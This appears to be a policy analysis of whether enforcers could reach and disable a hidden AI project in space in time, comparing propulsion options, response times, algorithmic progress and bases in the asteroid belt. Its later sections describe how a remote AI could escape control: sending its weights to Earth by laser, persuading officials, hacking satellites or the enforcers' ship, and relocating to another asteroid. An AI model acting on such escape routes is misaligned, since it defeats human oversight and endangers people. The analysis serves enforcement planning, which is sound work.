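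The last column shows why no one has built it. NASA's Dawn probe, which visited the asteroid Vesta and then Ceres between 2011 and 2018, changed its velocity by about 11.5 km/s with its ion engines, one of the largest changes any spacecraft has achieved. The 4 AU trip needs 42 times as much, and a one-tonne ship with chemical engines would need propellant with more mass than the Milky Way to make it.

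A much faster exhaust would reduce the propellant to a reasonable amount, but it would take enormous power. At an exhaust speed of 300 km/s, the engine would have to put about 15,000 watts into the exhaust for each kilogram of the ship's mass at departure. The nuclear spacecraft that NASA is now building will have less than 2 watts of reactor power per kilogram.

The formula doesn't work for weaker engines. At Earth's distance, the Sun's pull on a ship is about 1/1,650 as strong as gravity at Earth's surface, and a ship whose engine accelerates it less than that can't fly straight out. It spirals outward over months or years, as the Dawn spacecraft did on its seven-and-a-half-year trip to Ceres, which included more than a year at Vesta.

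### Engines in 2026

| Engine | Typical exhaust speed | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | up to 4.4 km/s | Flown on almost every mission |
| Solar electric | 15–30 km/s | Flown, for example on Dawn and Psyche |
| Nuclear thermal | about 9 km/s | Tested on the ground, never flown |
| Nuclear electric | 15–50 km/s | Reactors and thrusters flown separately; first interplanetary mission due in 2028 |
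| Laser-thermal | about 30 km/s | Proposed, with small laboratory experiments |
| Fusion | hundreds of km/s or more | Proposed, with laboratory work under way |

A *nuclear thermal* engine pumps hydrogen through a hot reactor and out of a nozzle. Its exhaust is twice as fast as a chemical engine's, so the same share of propellant gives twice the delta-v, although the reactor and the bulky hydrogen tanks reduce the gain. The United States ran such engines on test stands in the 1960s. In 2023 NASA and the military research agency DARPA began DRACO, a project to fly one as early as 2027, but DARPA later dropped it. In The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power*, DARPA's deputy director Rob McHenry explains that cheaper launches had made the engine's efficiency less valuable, and that ground testing would have required expensive new facilities.

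Some work has continued. In 2025, NASA ran more than 100 tests on a full-scale model of a nuclear thermal reactor, pumping propellant through it without nuclear fuel inside. The flow caused no destructive vibrations. Machi reports in *U.S. Space Nuclear Plans Are Rescued After 2025 Setback* that the company Dark Fission wants to launch a prototype nuclear-powered spacecraft by 2029.

*Nuclear electric* propulsion uses a reactor to generate electricity, which ionizes a gas and drives it out of a thruster. An Energy Department official quoted in *MIT Technology Review Reports NASA Plans Nuclear-Powered Mars Spacecraft by 2028* (2026) calls it "very low thrust, but very efficient." Reactors have worked in orbit for decades. The United States launched one in 1965, and the Soviet Union launched dozens, often to power spy satellites.

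NASA's Space Reactor-1 Freedom would be the first spacecraft to carry a nuclear reactor to another planet. According to NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom*, the spacecraft weighs 12 tonnes and its reactor system will produce 20 kW of electricity. If the thrusters use 60 percent of that power to expel exhaust at 27 km/s, they produce 0.9 newtons of thrust, about the weight of a small apple on Earth. At that thrust, the spacecraft needs five months to change its speed by 1 km/s.

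The reactor may not power most of the trip to Mars. In October, World Nuclear News' *NASA, DOE join forces for 'new era' of space technologies* (2026) reported that the reactor would start 48 hours into the mission and power the thrusters on the way. By late November the plan had changed. Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026) describes a first run to collect data, after which the reactor shuts down and solar panels take over for the cruise. Engineers will restart it once the ship has released its three helicopters at Mars. The mission can show that a reactor works far from Earth, but a nuclear electric ship would need many times more power per kilogram to outrun chemical rockets.

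Fusion is the only engine in the table that might come near the constant-thrust figures. Helicity Space says a large version of its planned drive could take 450 tonnes to Mars and back in under four months. Space Daily's *NASA has awarded Helicity Space an early-stage grant to test the feasibility* (2026) reports that NASA has paid only for a nine-month feasibility study, focused on small robotic probes to the edge of the solar system. The British startup Pulsar Fusion hopes to fly a demonstration in 2027, according to Live Science's *Everything we know about space travel is going to change*. Even if that succeeds, a ship that can carry inspectors would need much more development, so an enforcement plan for the next ten years shouldn't count on fusion.

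### A proposal for Mars in 45 days

The most detailed of these fast proposals keeps the power source on the ground. *Design of a rapid transit to Mars mission using laser-thermal propulsion* (Duplay, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a 100 MW laser array, 10 meters across, that shines on a ship up to 50,000 km away. An inflatable mirror on the ship focuses the light into a chamber of hydrogen, and the heated gas leaves the engine at about 29 km/s. After 58 minutes of thrust, a one-tonne payload is on its way to Mars. The engine can then return to its starting orbit, still within reach of the laser, and push another payload.

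The calculated flight departs on September 20, 2020, a month and a half after NASA's Perseverance rover left, and the laser-driven payload would have reached Mars three and a half months before the rover. The departure takes 13.95 km/s of delta-v, for which the laser ship needs 700 kg of hydrogen and a chemical stage would need 73 tonnes of propellant.

Stopping is the hard part, because there is no laser at Mars to slow the ship. Braking into orbit there would take another 12.65 km/s, and a chemical engine would leave less than 6 percent of the original tonne as payload. Duplay and colleagues instead send the ship through the Martian atmosphere at 16 km/s and let friction slow it. In their simulation, the heat shield has to withstand 2,200 watts per square centimeter, which one new material has done in tests. The ship also undergoes eight times Earth's gravity for several minutes, close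 to the limit of what people can tolerate. Duplay and colleagues conclude that the maneuver may suit only ships without a crew.

Enforcers could not use this method at an asteroid or the Moon, where there is no air to brake in. Duplay and colleagues mention that a Martian settlement might build its own laser that could slow arriving ships, but enforcers couldn't rely on a laser controlled by the people they were coming to stop.

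The same technology works much better for flybys, because a ship that doesn't stop needs a large delta-v only near Earth. NASA has asked inventors for engines that could carry a spacecraft 5 AU in one year and 40 AU in five, at average speeds of 24 and 38 km/s. A ship that met both goals could pass Jupiter in about ten months and Neptune in under four years. For now these are only requests, and nobody has built the laser.

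### A ship on standby or one built after the alarm

Having a ship ready matters more than having a fast one, at least for trips as far out as the asteroid belt. New Horizons had secured its funding by the summer of 2002, according to Universe Today's *New Horizons Mission to Pluto*, and launched three and a half years later. NASA announced Space Reactor-1 Freedom on March 24, 2026, and plans to launch it in December 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NASA announces plan for space nuclear propulsion by 2028* (2026). That schedule allows 33 months. Space Daily's *NASA's plan to put a nuclear reactor on a Mars-bound spacecraft* (2026) reports that such a craft typically takes a decade to get ready and that NASA hopes to save time by combining two existing programs.

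The table compares four ways of reaching the asteroid at 2.5 AU, assuming the building time of New Horizons and the 2-month fixed delay from the earlier examples.

| Ship | Departs after | Flight | Arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| On standby, window open | 2 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| On standby, window just missed | 18 months | 14 months | 32 months |
| Built after the alarm | 42 months | 14 months | 56 months |
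| Built after the alarm, twice as fast | 42 months | 7 months | 49 months |

Even with the worst possible alignment, the standby ship arrives ten months before the new one leaves Earth, so no engine could get the new ship there first.

A ship kept ready must store its propellant, and the most efficient chemical propellants, liquid hydrogen and oxygen, slowly boil away unless they are refrigerated. Storable propellants last for years at ordinary temperatures but have an exhaust speed of only about 3.2 km/s. A ship that arrives at Ceres weighing 10 tonnes, including its empty tanks, would weigh about 90 tonnes in Earth orbit with hydrogen and oxygen, or 210 tonnes with storable propellants. Launching it at today's price of $1,500 per kilogram would cost about $140 million or $320 million, respectively. An authority would need several such ships to respond to more than one alarm, and would have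 to replace them as they aged.

The European Space Agency is preparing something similar for science. Its Comet Interceptor will wait about 1.5 million km from Earth until astronomers find a suitable comet, then fly past it. It can reach only comets that come close to Earth's orbit, so it could not reach a site in the asteroid belt. But it will test whether a craft can wait in space for a target that no one has yet found.

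If regular cargo ships serve the asteroid belt by then, enforcers could also take over one that is about to leave and load inspectors in place of machinery. Getting a ship this way might take weeks instead of years. It would still have to wait for a launch window, because a company that pays for its own propellant has little reason to buy a ship with enough delta-v to leave at other times.

The cheapest ship to keep ready is one that can only fly past its target or hit it. With storable propellants, a 10-tonne craft of this kind would weigh about 46 tonnes in Earth orbit and cost $70 million to launch, less than a quarter as much as one that can stop. An authority with a small budget would be tempted to buy only these. If it did, it could not inspect a suspicious refinery before deciding whether to destroy it.

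## Where enforcers arrive too late

Suppose the enforcers keep a ship on standby, fuelled and able to stop at its destination. Whether it reaches a hidden project in time depends on how much longer the project needs, how soon the ship leaves and how fast it travels.

### The critical distance

These three quantities give the distance beyond which the ship arrives too late:

critical distance = average speed × (project time − fixed delay).

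To keep the formula short, the fixed delay here includes the time to disable the site. In the earlier examples, the enforcers took two months to decide and prepare and one month to disable the site, so the fixed delay is 90 days. The formula leaves out light lag, which is at most a few hours.

The examples below use average speeds of 10 and 30 km/s. To average 30 km/s and stop at its destination, a ship needs about 60 km/s of delta-v, five times what the Dawn probe achieved.

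The table applies the formula to the three cases. The training run uses 10,000 H100-equivalents and 10^26 FLOP, about enough to match the frontier models of 2026. The research project takes ten years and aims at AI that matches top human experts.

| Project | Project time | Time left for the flight | Critical distance at 10 km/s | Critical distance at 30 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, already running | 0 | none | none | none |
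| Training run, evidence leaves halfway | 145 days | 55 days | 0.3 AU | 1.0 AU |
| Training run, evidence leaves at the start | 290 days | 200 days | 1.2 AU | 3.5 AU |
| Research, evidence leaves at the start | 10 years | 9.8 years | 21 AU | 62 AU |

These distances are lengths of the ship's path, which is usually longer than the straight line from Earth to the site. An asteroid 2.5 AU from the Sun comes within 1.5 AU of Earth, but a ship on the minimum-energy route travels 5.2 AU along a curve to reach it. The formula also assumes that the ship can leave on any day. Both simplifications favor the enforcers, so a ship of that speed will arrive too late at any site beyond the critical distance and may arrive too late at some sites within it.

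Even when a ship is fast enough to fly almost straight, whether it arrives in time depends on the positions of the planets and asteroids. For a ship travelling at 30 km/s, an asteroid orbiting at 2.7 AU is within the 3.5 AU limit about three quarters of the time, and one at the outer edge of the main belt about half the time. For a ship travelling at 10 km/s, Mars is within the 1.2 AU limit only about a quarter of the time.

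### The answer for each region

The next table assumes that the fixed delay is 90 days and that evidence leaves when the training run or the research starts. As a check, the last column gives the range of response times, from the best launch date to the worst, for the slowest reasonable ship, which takes the minimum-energy route.

| Region | Existing-model case | Training-run case | Research case | Response time by the slow route |
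|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit and the Moon | Too late | In time | In time | about 93 days |
| Mars | Too late | Only under stated conditions | In time | 0.96–3.1 years |
| Main belt | Too late | Only under stated conditions | In time | 1.2–3.0 years |
| Jupiter and Saturn | Too late | Too late | In time | 3.0–7.4 years |
| Uranus and beyond | Too late | Too late | Only under stated conditions | 16 years or more |

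In the existing-model case, project time is zero, so a ship would arrive too late even at the Moon. Enforcers could succeed only if they had earlier evidence or if the chips needed a licence that was about to expire.

A training run near Earth is the easiest to stop, because the flight to the Moon takes only about three days. The time available there depends mainly on the number of chips. With 100,000 chips the run takes 29 days, so the enforcers would have 26 days to decide, prepare and disable the site.

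Enforcers can reach a training run on Mars or in the main belt in time only if their ship is fast enough. The ship has 200 days, so it must average 8.7 km/s for each AU of its path. That is 5 to 22 km/s for Mars, depending on where the planet is, and 10 to 37 km/s for the main belt. On the minimum-energy route to Mars, the enforcers finish 59 days too late. Even if they decided and launched within 11 days, the shortest delay that the historical cases suggest, they would be ten days late.

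With a somewhat faster ship, enforcers would come close to reaching Mars in time. NASA's Perseverance rover took 203 days to get there in 2020 and 2021. Enforcers who matched that flight would arrive three days after the training run ended, provided that a launch window was open when they were ready. An error of about three days in any of the inputs could change whether they arrive in time.

Enforcers cannot reach Jupiter during a training run, since their ship would have to average 36 km/s even when the planet is closest. A ten-year research project gives them enough time, because even a ship as slow as the Cassini probe, which took 6.7 years to reach Saturn, would need about eight years, including the longest wait for a launch window and the fixed delay.

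If the evidence leaves five years into the research, a ship on the minimum-energy route would still reach Jupiter in time. A ship as slow as Juno, which took 4.9 years, would arrive about two months late even if it didn't have to wait for a launch window. Neither ship would reach Saturn in time.

The slow route takes 16 years to Uranus and 31 years to Neptune. To stop even a ten-year project, enforcers need a ship that averages about 10 km/s to Uranus or 15 km/s to Neptune. New Horizons flew faster than that, but no spacecraft has flown that fast and then stopped at its destination.

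All these answers assume that the enforcers have a ship on standby. If they have to build one first, as NASA did with New Horizons, it leaves after 42 months at the earliest. That would be too late to stop a 290-day training run on the Moon, but they could still stop a ten-year research project in the main belt or at Jupiter.

### How better algorithms shrink the distance

With 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the same training run takes 7.9 years. At 30 km/s, the critical distance is about 48 AU, well beyond Neptune. But the operators can leave the chips switched off for two years while others improve the algorithms. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the run then takes 80 days, which is less than the fixed delay, so enforcers who first learn of the project from its heat arrive too late at any distance.

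The sixfold figure is a central estimate with a very wide range. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's capability rises when a developer trains it with more computing but the same methods, then attributed any further rise in the capability of frontier models to better methods. They had enough data to measure the effect of computing in only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. Separately, the three measurements imply yearly gains by factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and averaging the measurements gives a factor of six. With statistical error included, the factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50.

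Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family behind the highest figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, which are not always the most capable, the central estimate rose to nine.

The table shows what these rates would mean for the 1,000-chip project after two idle years. The 1.9-fold rate comes from Patel and Han's experiments on small models.

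| Yearly gain in efficiency | Length of the run | Critical distance at 30 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 years | 48 AU |
| 1.9-fold | 2.2 years | 12 AU |
| 4-fold | 180 days | 1.6 AU |
| 5-fold | 115 days | 0.4 AU |
| 6-fold | 80 days | none |
| 9-fold | 36 days | none |
| 20-fold | 7 days | none |

Enforcers could therefore stop a project beyond Neptune at the low end of the plausible rates, but could not stop one on the Moon at the high end. A small project probably gains less than the headline rate because, as Davidson notes, many improvements help less in small training runs.

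Earlier evidence offsets much of this. If the enforcers learn about the idle chips at the start of the two years, project time at the sixfold rate is 2.2 years instead of 80 days, and the critical distance is 12 AU.

The size of the training run is another weak assumption. According to Anthropic's disclosure, as quoted by backslashN, many of the company's models took "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP. If 3 × 10^25 FLOP were enough for dangerous capability, 10,000 chips would finish in 87 days, and again no ship would arrive in time. If it took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need 2.4 years, and a ship averaging 10 km/s could reach sites up to 4.5 AU away.

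Progress can eventually make such calculations pointless on Earth as well. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, rival governments can't verify an agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few computers. A hidden project would then have little reason to leave Earth.

### What could shorten or lengthen the research case

The ten-year figure comes from AI Futures Project's estimate for a hidden stock of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, far more than anyone is likely to ship to an asteroid soon. Larsen gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in the computing power used for research would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

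If that ratio holds for the whole research effort, a site with 150,000 H100-equivalents would need 60 years, or 35 to 80 years over the interval. The slowest route to Neptune takes at most 32 years, including the wait, so enforcers would arrive in time anywhere among the planets. The estimate is very uncertain, but this holds for every value in the interval.

The same relationship makes large sites dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a country could break an agreement after years of building data centers legally. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while regulators hold back the software. Each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The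 country could also immediately adopt all the algorithms that companies had published but regulators had banned.

Forethought concludes that a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, and that a few days of deliberation by its rivals could be fatal. If the project ran in a data center on the Moon, the flight there would take three of those seven days, leaving enforcers four days to assess the evidence, decide, launch and disable the site. They would not be able to stop a project any farther away in time.

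This matters for places that hold large amounts of computing for permitted purposes, such as a future lunar data center or the full Starmind system, but it would not help the operators of a tunnel with 5,000 chips. For those larger places, no ship arrives in time in the research case, just as in the existing-model case.

Forethought leans toward the opposite policy, in which governments freeze the amount of hardware and let software improve slowly. That would remove the risk of a one-week project at a large site, but better software would be more likely to leak to small hidden sites. Legal developers could limit leaks by guarding their methods and designing software that runs badly on other hardware. Among remote sites, enforcers should therefore worry more about large legal ones under Plan A and small hidden ones under a hardware freeze.

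### Replacing single values with probabilities

When the inputs are this uncertain, the probability of arriving in time is more useful to enforcers than a single critical distance. They can estimate that probability by assigning probabilities to several possible values of each input, then adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which response time is shorter than project time.

Take an asteroid 2.5 AU from the Sun, where a project has 1,000 chips. The operators wait one year for better algorithms before starting a run that would have needed 10^26 FLOP with the old ones, and the heat of the run is the first evidence. Three things are uncertain:

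- The yearly gain in efficiency is 1.9 (with a probability of 20 percent), 4 (30 percent), 6 (30 percent) or 20 (20 percent).
- The fixed delay, including a month to disable the site, is 40 days (25 percent), 90 days (50 percent) or 270 days (25 percent).
- The wait for a launch window is anywhere from 0 to 489 days, with every length equally likely.

The probabilities are invented, but the values come from the estimates and historical cases above. The flight itself takes 423 days on the minimum-energy route. Enforcers succeed if the wait is shorter than

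project time − fixed delay − 423 days.

With a fourfold gain, for example, the run takes 721 days. If the fixed delay is 90 days, the enforcers can afford to wait 208 days for a window. The chance that the wait is that short is 208 ÷ 489, or 43 percent. The other combinations follow in the same way:

| Yearly gain | Project time | Chance with a 40-day delay | With a 90-day delay | With a 270-day delay |
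|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1,518 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-fold | 721 days | 53% | 43% | 6% |
| 6-fold | 481 days | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 20-fold | 144 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Weighting each entry by the probabilities of its row and column gives the enforcers a 31 percent chance of finishing in time. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that algorithms improve more slowly than expected. A calculation with single values would have missed it, because with a sixfold gain, a 90-day delay and an average wait, the enforcers finish nine months too late.

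The same method shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change | Chance of arriving in time |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| The fixed delay is never longer than 90 days | 34% |
| Evidence leaves a year earlier, when the chips arrive | 67% |
| The ship averages 30 km/s over a 3 AU path and can leave on any day | 80% |
| The operators time the run so that the ship just misses a window | 20% |

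Quicker decisions help very little here, because a slow ship arrives too late for most of the fast projects however soon officials decide. Earlier evidence more than doubles the chance of arriving in time and needs no new engine. The fastest ship raises that chance further, but nobody can build one yet.

The last row matters because start times may not be "equally likely". Operators choose when to start, and they can look up launch windows as easily as enforcers can.

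The calculation also treats the inputs as independent. A government that can get the newest algorithms may also be good at stalling an investigation, so short project times could coincide with long delays. In this example that hardly matters, because the fastest projects would have escaped anyway. If they always coincide with the longest delays, the chance of escape is 33 percent.

With more inputs, a computer can draw a random value for each input several thousand times and count how often the enforcers succeed. The draws should match the stated ranges, so for Larsen's interval, one in ten should be below 3.5 and one in ten above 8.

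### Common errors

A signal takes 35 to 52 minutes to reach Jupiter, so enforcers can respond within an hour only if something at the site can act on the signal. If they have to send a ship on the minimum-energy route, the response takes at least three years, some 30,000 times as long as the signal.

A subtler mistake is to measure the project's time and the enforcers' time from different events. In the first worked example, the project takes 24 months. If the evidence leaves 8 months in, enforcers who need another 17 months finish a month late. Someone who compares those 17 months with the full 24 would think the enforcers had seven months to spare.

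Estimates can also go wrong by assuming that a ship flies past the site when it has to stop there. With a delta-v of 30 km/s, a ship crosses 3 AU in 173 days if it doesn't brake and in 346 days if it does. With the usual 90-day fixed delay included, the ship that doesn't brake arrives 27 days before the 290-day training run ends. The ship that brakes arrives 146 days after the run ends, and only that ship can put inspectors on the asteroid. It would need a delta-v of about 52 km/s to get there in time.

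## What a late arrival can still prevent

A dangerous AI in a tunnel on an asteroid hasn't yet harmed anyone on Earth. Its signals or its machines first have to get there, and both take time. Enforcers who are too late to keep a project from reaching dangerous capability may therefore still prevent most of the harm. If h is the time between dangerous capability and serious harm elsewhere, they succeed when

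response time < project time + h.

In the earlier example of 10,000 chips on an asteroid, the enforcers finish 7.5 months after the training run ends, but they still prevent the harm if h is longer than that. If the operators brought a finished model, h would have to exceed the full 17-month response time. People living at the site have no such grace period before they can be harmed.

### Persuasion and intrusion

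Written messages need very little bandwidth. According to NASA's *Deep Space Optical Communications (DSOC)*, a laser on the Psyche spacecraft sent data to Earth from 2.7 AU away at up to 8.3 megabits per second. At that rate, sending the text of a long novel takes about one second. An AI in the asteroid belt could write to thousands of people a day and offer them money or inventions in return for help. It would wait at least 45 minutes for each reply, so it could exchange letters but not hold phone conversations.

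Breaking into a computer usually takes many exchanges with it, and a hundred exchanges at 45 minutes each take about three days. It would be quicker to send a small program to a computer on Earth and have it do the work from there.

Both methods need access to Earth's networks. For now, only a few large antennas and telescopes can exchange much data with the asteroid belt, so the authority could ask their operators to cut off a suspicious site within hours. Cutting off a site would get harder if settlements became common and thousands of companies had their own links.

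### Sending the model itself

At 25 megabits per second, the rate Psyche's laser reached at 1.5 AU, sending a terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) takes 320,000 seconds, or 3.7 days.

The rate falls with the square of the distance because the beam spreads out. Confirming this was a key goal of the experiment, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Laser Comms Demo Makes Deep Space Record, Completes First Phase*. Between 1.5 and 2.7 AU, the rule predicts a drop from 25 to 7.7 megabits per second, close to the 8.3 that NASA measured. The table extends the results to the outer planets using the same rule. Its last column is for the stolen model from the earlier examples.

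| Distance from Earth | Megabits per second | One terabyte | Model of 3.6 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 AU (Mars at its closest) | 267 | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| 1.5 AU | 25 | 3.7 days | 13 days |
| 2.7 AU (Mars at its farthest) | 8.3 | 11 days | 40 days |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter) | 2.2 | 41 days | 5 months |
| 9.6 AU (Saturn) | 0.66 | 4.6 months | 1.4 years |
| 30 AU (Neptune) | 0.067 | 3.8 years | 14 years |

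These are peak rates. On the day of the 2.7 AU test, the link sustained only 6.25 megabits per second, and a telescope on Earth can see a given asteroid for only part of each day. NASA JPL's *Deep Space Optical Communications (DSOC)* gives the experiment's total as 13.6 terabits, or 1.7 terabytes, over 65 sessions in almost two years. That is less than half of the stolen model. Lasers can carry up to 100 times as much data as radio, so sending a terabyte by radio from 2.7 AU might take three years.

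A hidden project could build a much better link, though. Sending a model from Neptune at one gigabit per second, as in the earlier example, would require a link about 15,000 times as strong as Psyche's. A mirror ten times as wide would concentrate the beam a hundredfold, and a laser 150 times as powerful would supply the rest. A site that draws megawatts could easily power that laser.

Someone also has to receive the model. Psyche's signals went to a California telescope with a 5-meter mirror. Running the stolen model takes about 45 H100s, almost three times the limit Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored chips. If the accomplice is on Earth, enforcers can reach both the telescope and the chips quickly.

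This defense has gaps. An intruder could run the model in a legal data center without the center's owner knowing, and another settlement, out of reach of enforcers near Earth, could receive it. The operators of a research project could also send an accomplice only their method, a few megabytes of text and code that would arrive within seconds and could turn the accomplice's research project into a training run.

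Enforcers who arrive late can't undo a transmission. From the asteroid belt, a link like Psyche's could deliver the whole model in about 40 days of continuous sending, while the enforcers in the example arrive months later. After a transmission, their arrival helps only if nobody was able to receive the copy, or if the site's records show where it went.

### Building up industry during the voyage

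Machines sent from the site to Earth have the same transit times as the enforcers' ship. The project could also use those months or years to build factories, in which case the danger depends on how quickly the factories multiply.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a robotic industry that starts with 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment on the Moon. The machines dig up soil, refine metals and print parts for the next generation of machines. Metzger and colleagues assume that the industry triples every year once it can supply itself, so it doubles every 7.6 months.

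Estimates for Earth are somewhat slower. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate how fast an economy without human workers could grow. That economy's output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the current average doubling time of robot production at about three years, and output can't rise much faster until new factories open.

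Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a faster case, in which a single company with superior AI overtakes everyone else. If the company started with $1 trillion of machines and buildings and doubled them every month, after nine months it would own more than the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Forethought thought such fast growth unlikely soon after AI matches human workers, but later found it more plausible once AI has gone through a software intelligence explosion.

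The table compares these rates. The last column starts with $20 billion, roughly what it would cost today to set up 10,000 chips with their own power supply at Ceres.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 2 years | Doublings in 6 years | Growth in 6 years | $20 billion becomes $400 trillion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (robot production today) | 0.7 | 2 | 4-fold | 43 years |
| 1 year (automated economy on Earth) | 2 | 6 | 64-fold | 14 years |
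| 7.6 months (space industry) | 3.2 | 9.5 | 730-fold | 9 years |
| 1 month (the company above) | 24 | 72 | impossible | 14 months |

Growth at the rate in the last row would have to stop within six years, because by then 1,300 tonnes of equipment would outweigh Jupiter. At the two middle rates, enforcers who arrive after six years find an industry worth 0.3 to 4 percent of the world's present capital. These percentages overstate the site's industry, since most of the $20 billion pays for transport. Shubov (2021) estimates in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* that a first factory needs about 50 doublings to grow into an industry that surrounds the Sun, which takes 32 years at 7.6 months per doubling.

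The site would also run short of chips, which are among the last things that the industry modeled by Metzger and colleagues starts to make. If each generation of machines takes two years, a site that starts with the simplest equipment still has to import its chips after six years. It could have many more furnaces and solar panels by then, but no more computing power for the AI. With the 3D printers on sale when they wrote, one generation might take ten years instead of two.

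A capable AI might do better than the plan, which relies at first on people on Earth steering the robots remotely. That is manageable on the Moon, but the signal delay is too long in the asteroid belt. An AI at the site could steer the robots without that delay and could perhaps find faster ways to make parts.

The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* presents a head start as more dangerous. It describes a hypothetical company that poses as an asteroid miner while it builds solar collectors around the Sun and uses their power to build more. After four years the collectors cover about 80 times their original area, having grown at nearly the same pace as in the lunar model. A rival who noticed only then would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. The post gives only about a 20 percent chance that anyone could hide such work, and even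 then not for long. One commenter objects that most of the technology doesn't exist, and that developing it would take a program larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret.

Enforcers have an easier task than this rival because they only have to disable the industry, not match it. Growth mainly increases the time they need to disable it. If the site triples in size every year, it is 3.6 times as large after a 14-month flight, and disabling it might take three or four months instead of the one allowed. After six years it is 730 times as large and probably spread over several asteroids, so one ship would no longer be enough.

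### An AI that controls only satellites

A writer with a background in space science has examined what an AI could do without any machines or helpers on the ground. The writer assumes that a superintelligent AI has taken over several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites, for example by breaking into their ground stations. It cannot control military satellites, and on the internet it can do only simple things, such as contacting people or trading shares. The writer then considers how far it could plausibly take three abilities: falsifying GPS signals, interfering with broadcasts and communications, and spying from orbit.

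In this analysis, the AI could easily cause widespread disruption. It could also coerce some people and governments and control limited areas for a while, but it probably couldn't keep control of the world. A complete GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, around a tenth of the daily cost of COVID-19. Less than 5 percent of global communication goes by satellite. Governments could switch most systems to backups within hours to weeks, and they could also shut down the hijacked ground stations. The AI couldn't replace the satellites it lost, so its position would get worse over time.

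The writer points out that the scenario leaves out governments that use such an AI themselves, and much of the rivalry between countries. The writer also thinks that satellites would be more dangerous combined with other means of attack, and that the AI would do better to influence people quietly, for instance by leaking secrets to journalists, than to attack openly and reveal which satellites it controlled.

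An AI on an asteroid would be worse at using hijacked satellites, because its commands would take many minutes to arrive, but it would be much better protected. Nobody could shut it down from a ground station, and if it had factories it could replace what it lost. The analysis is therefore reassuring about a remote site with a few thousand chips and no industry, but much less so about one that has had years to build.

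### What an AI could do before the ship arrives

The operators will probably know that a ship is coming. During a 14-month flight, the 4,000 copies of the stolen model that run on 1,000 chips would do about 4,700 years of work.

Some of that work could go into escaping. One of Nvidia's half-tonne space computers can run the model, so a small craft could carry the model to another asteroid, and the enforcers would find an empty tunnel. The copies could also write to politicians who might recall the ship, or look for flaws in the ship's software, which takes orders by radio. They might design weapons or defences, which would make the enforcers' task more dangerous.

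How far such preparations get depends on how capable the AI is. The frontier models of 2026 could attempt the break-ins. Binder notes that the US government briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because it was so good at hacking. But Binder also considers current systems far from able to do all the work people do, so they could hardly build an industry by themselves. If the hidden project's AI is no more capable than these models, a ship that arrives a few months late can still prevent a great deal, provided someone on Earth watches for transmissions. If the project has produced a superintelligence, h could be very short, and no published estimate of industrial growth puts a reliable lower limit on it.

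Even then the ship may be worth sending. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it were years, or perhaps only months, ahead in an intelligence explosion, provided nobody attacked it physically or imposed a very strict trade embargo. A late ship can still attack, and an embargo can start much sooner. On the day the evidence arrives, the authority can stop chip shipments to the region and begin checking large telescopes and data centers on Earth. By the test above, every month these measures add to h is worth as much as a month off the flight.

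## Stationing enforcement in advance

Enforcers who leave Earth only after an alarm need more than a year to reach most of the asteroid belt. An authority could instead keep ships in the belt, search cargo before it leaves Earth, forbid settlement for a time, or put guards in the settlements. All of these cost money or restrict freedom, even if nobody starts a hidden project.

### Bases in the asteroid belt

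A ship that averages 30 km/s covers 0.52 AU in 30 days. If the main belt were a thin ring 2.7 AU from the Sun, it would be 2π × 2.7 = 17.0 AU around. A base reaches 0.52 AU in each direction, or 1.04 AU of the ring, so the number of bases is

17.0 ÷ 1.04 = 16.3,

rounded up to 17. The table gives the number for other speeds and deadlines.

| Average speed | Every point within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
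|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/s | 98 bases | 33 | 17 |
| 10 km/s | 49 | 17 | 9 |
| 30 km/s | 17 | 6 | 3 |

These figures ignore the Sun's gravity, so they are less accurate for slower ships. Chemical rockets can achieve only the speed in the first row, because a ship that averages 5 km/s and stops already needs 10 km/s of delta-v.

With 17 bases, even slow ships could stop a 290-day training run. After the usual 90-day fixed delay and a flight of at most 180 days, enforcers would arrive with 20 days to spare if the evidence left the site when the run began. At 30 km/s they would have 170 days to spare, or 25 days if the evidence left only halfway through the run. They could also leave on almost any day, since a base and its neighbors circle the Sun at nearly the same speed. But no ship in the table would arrive in time to stop 100,000 chips from finishing the run in 29 days.

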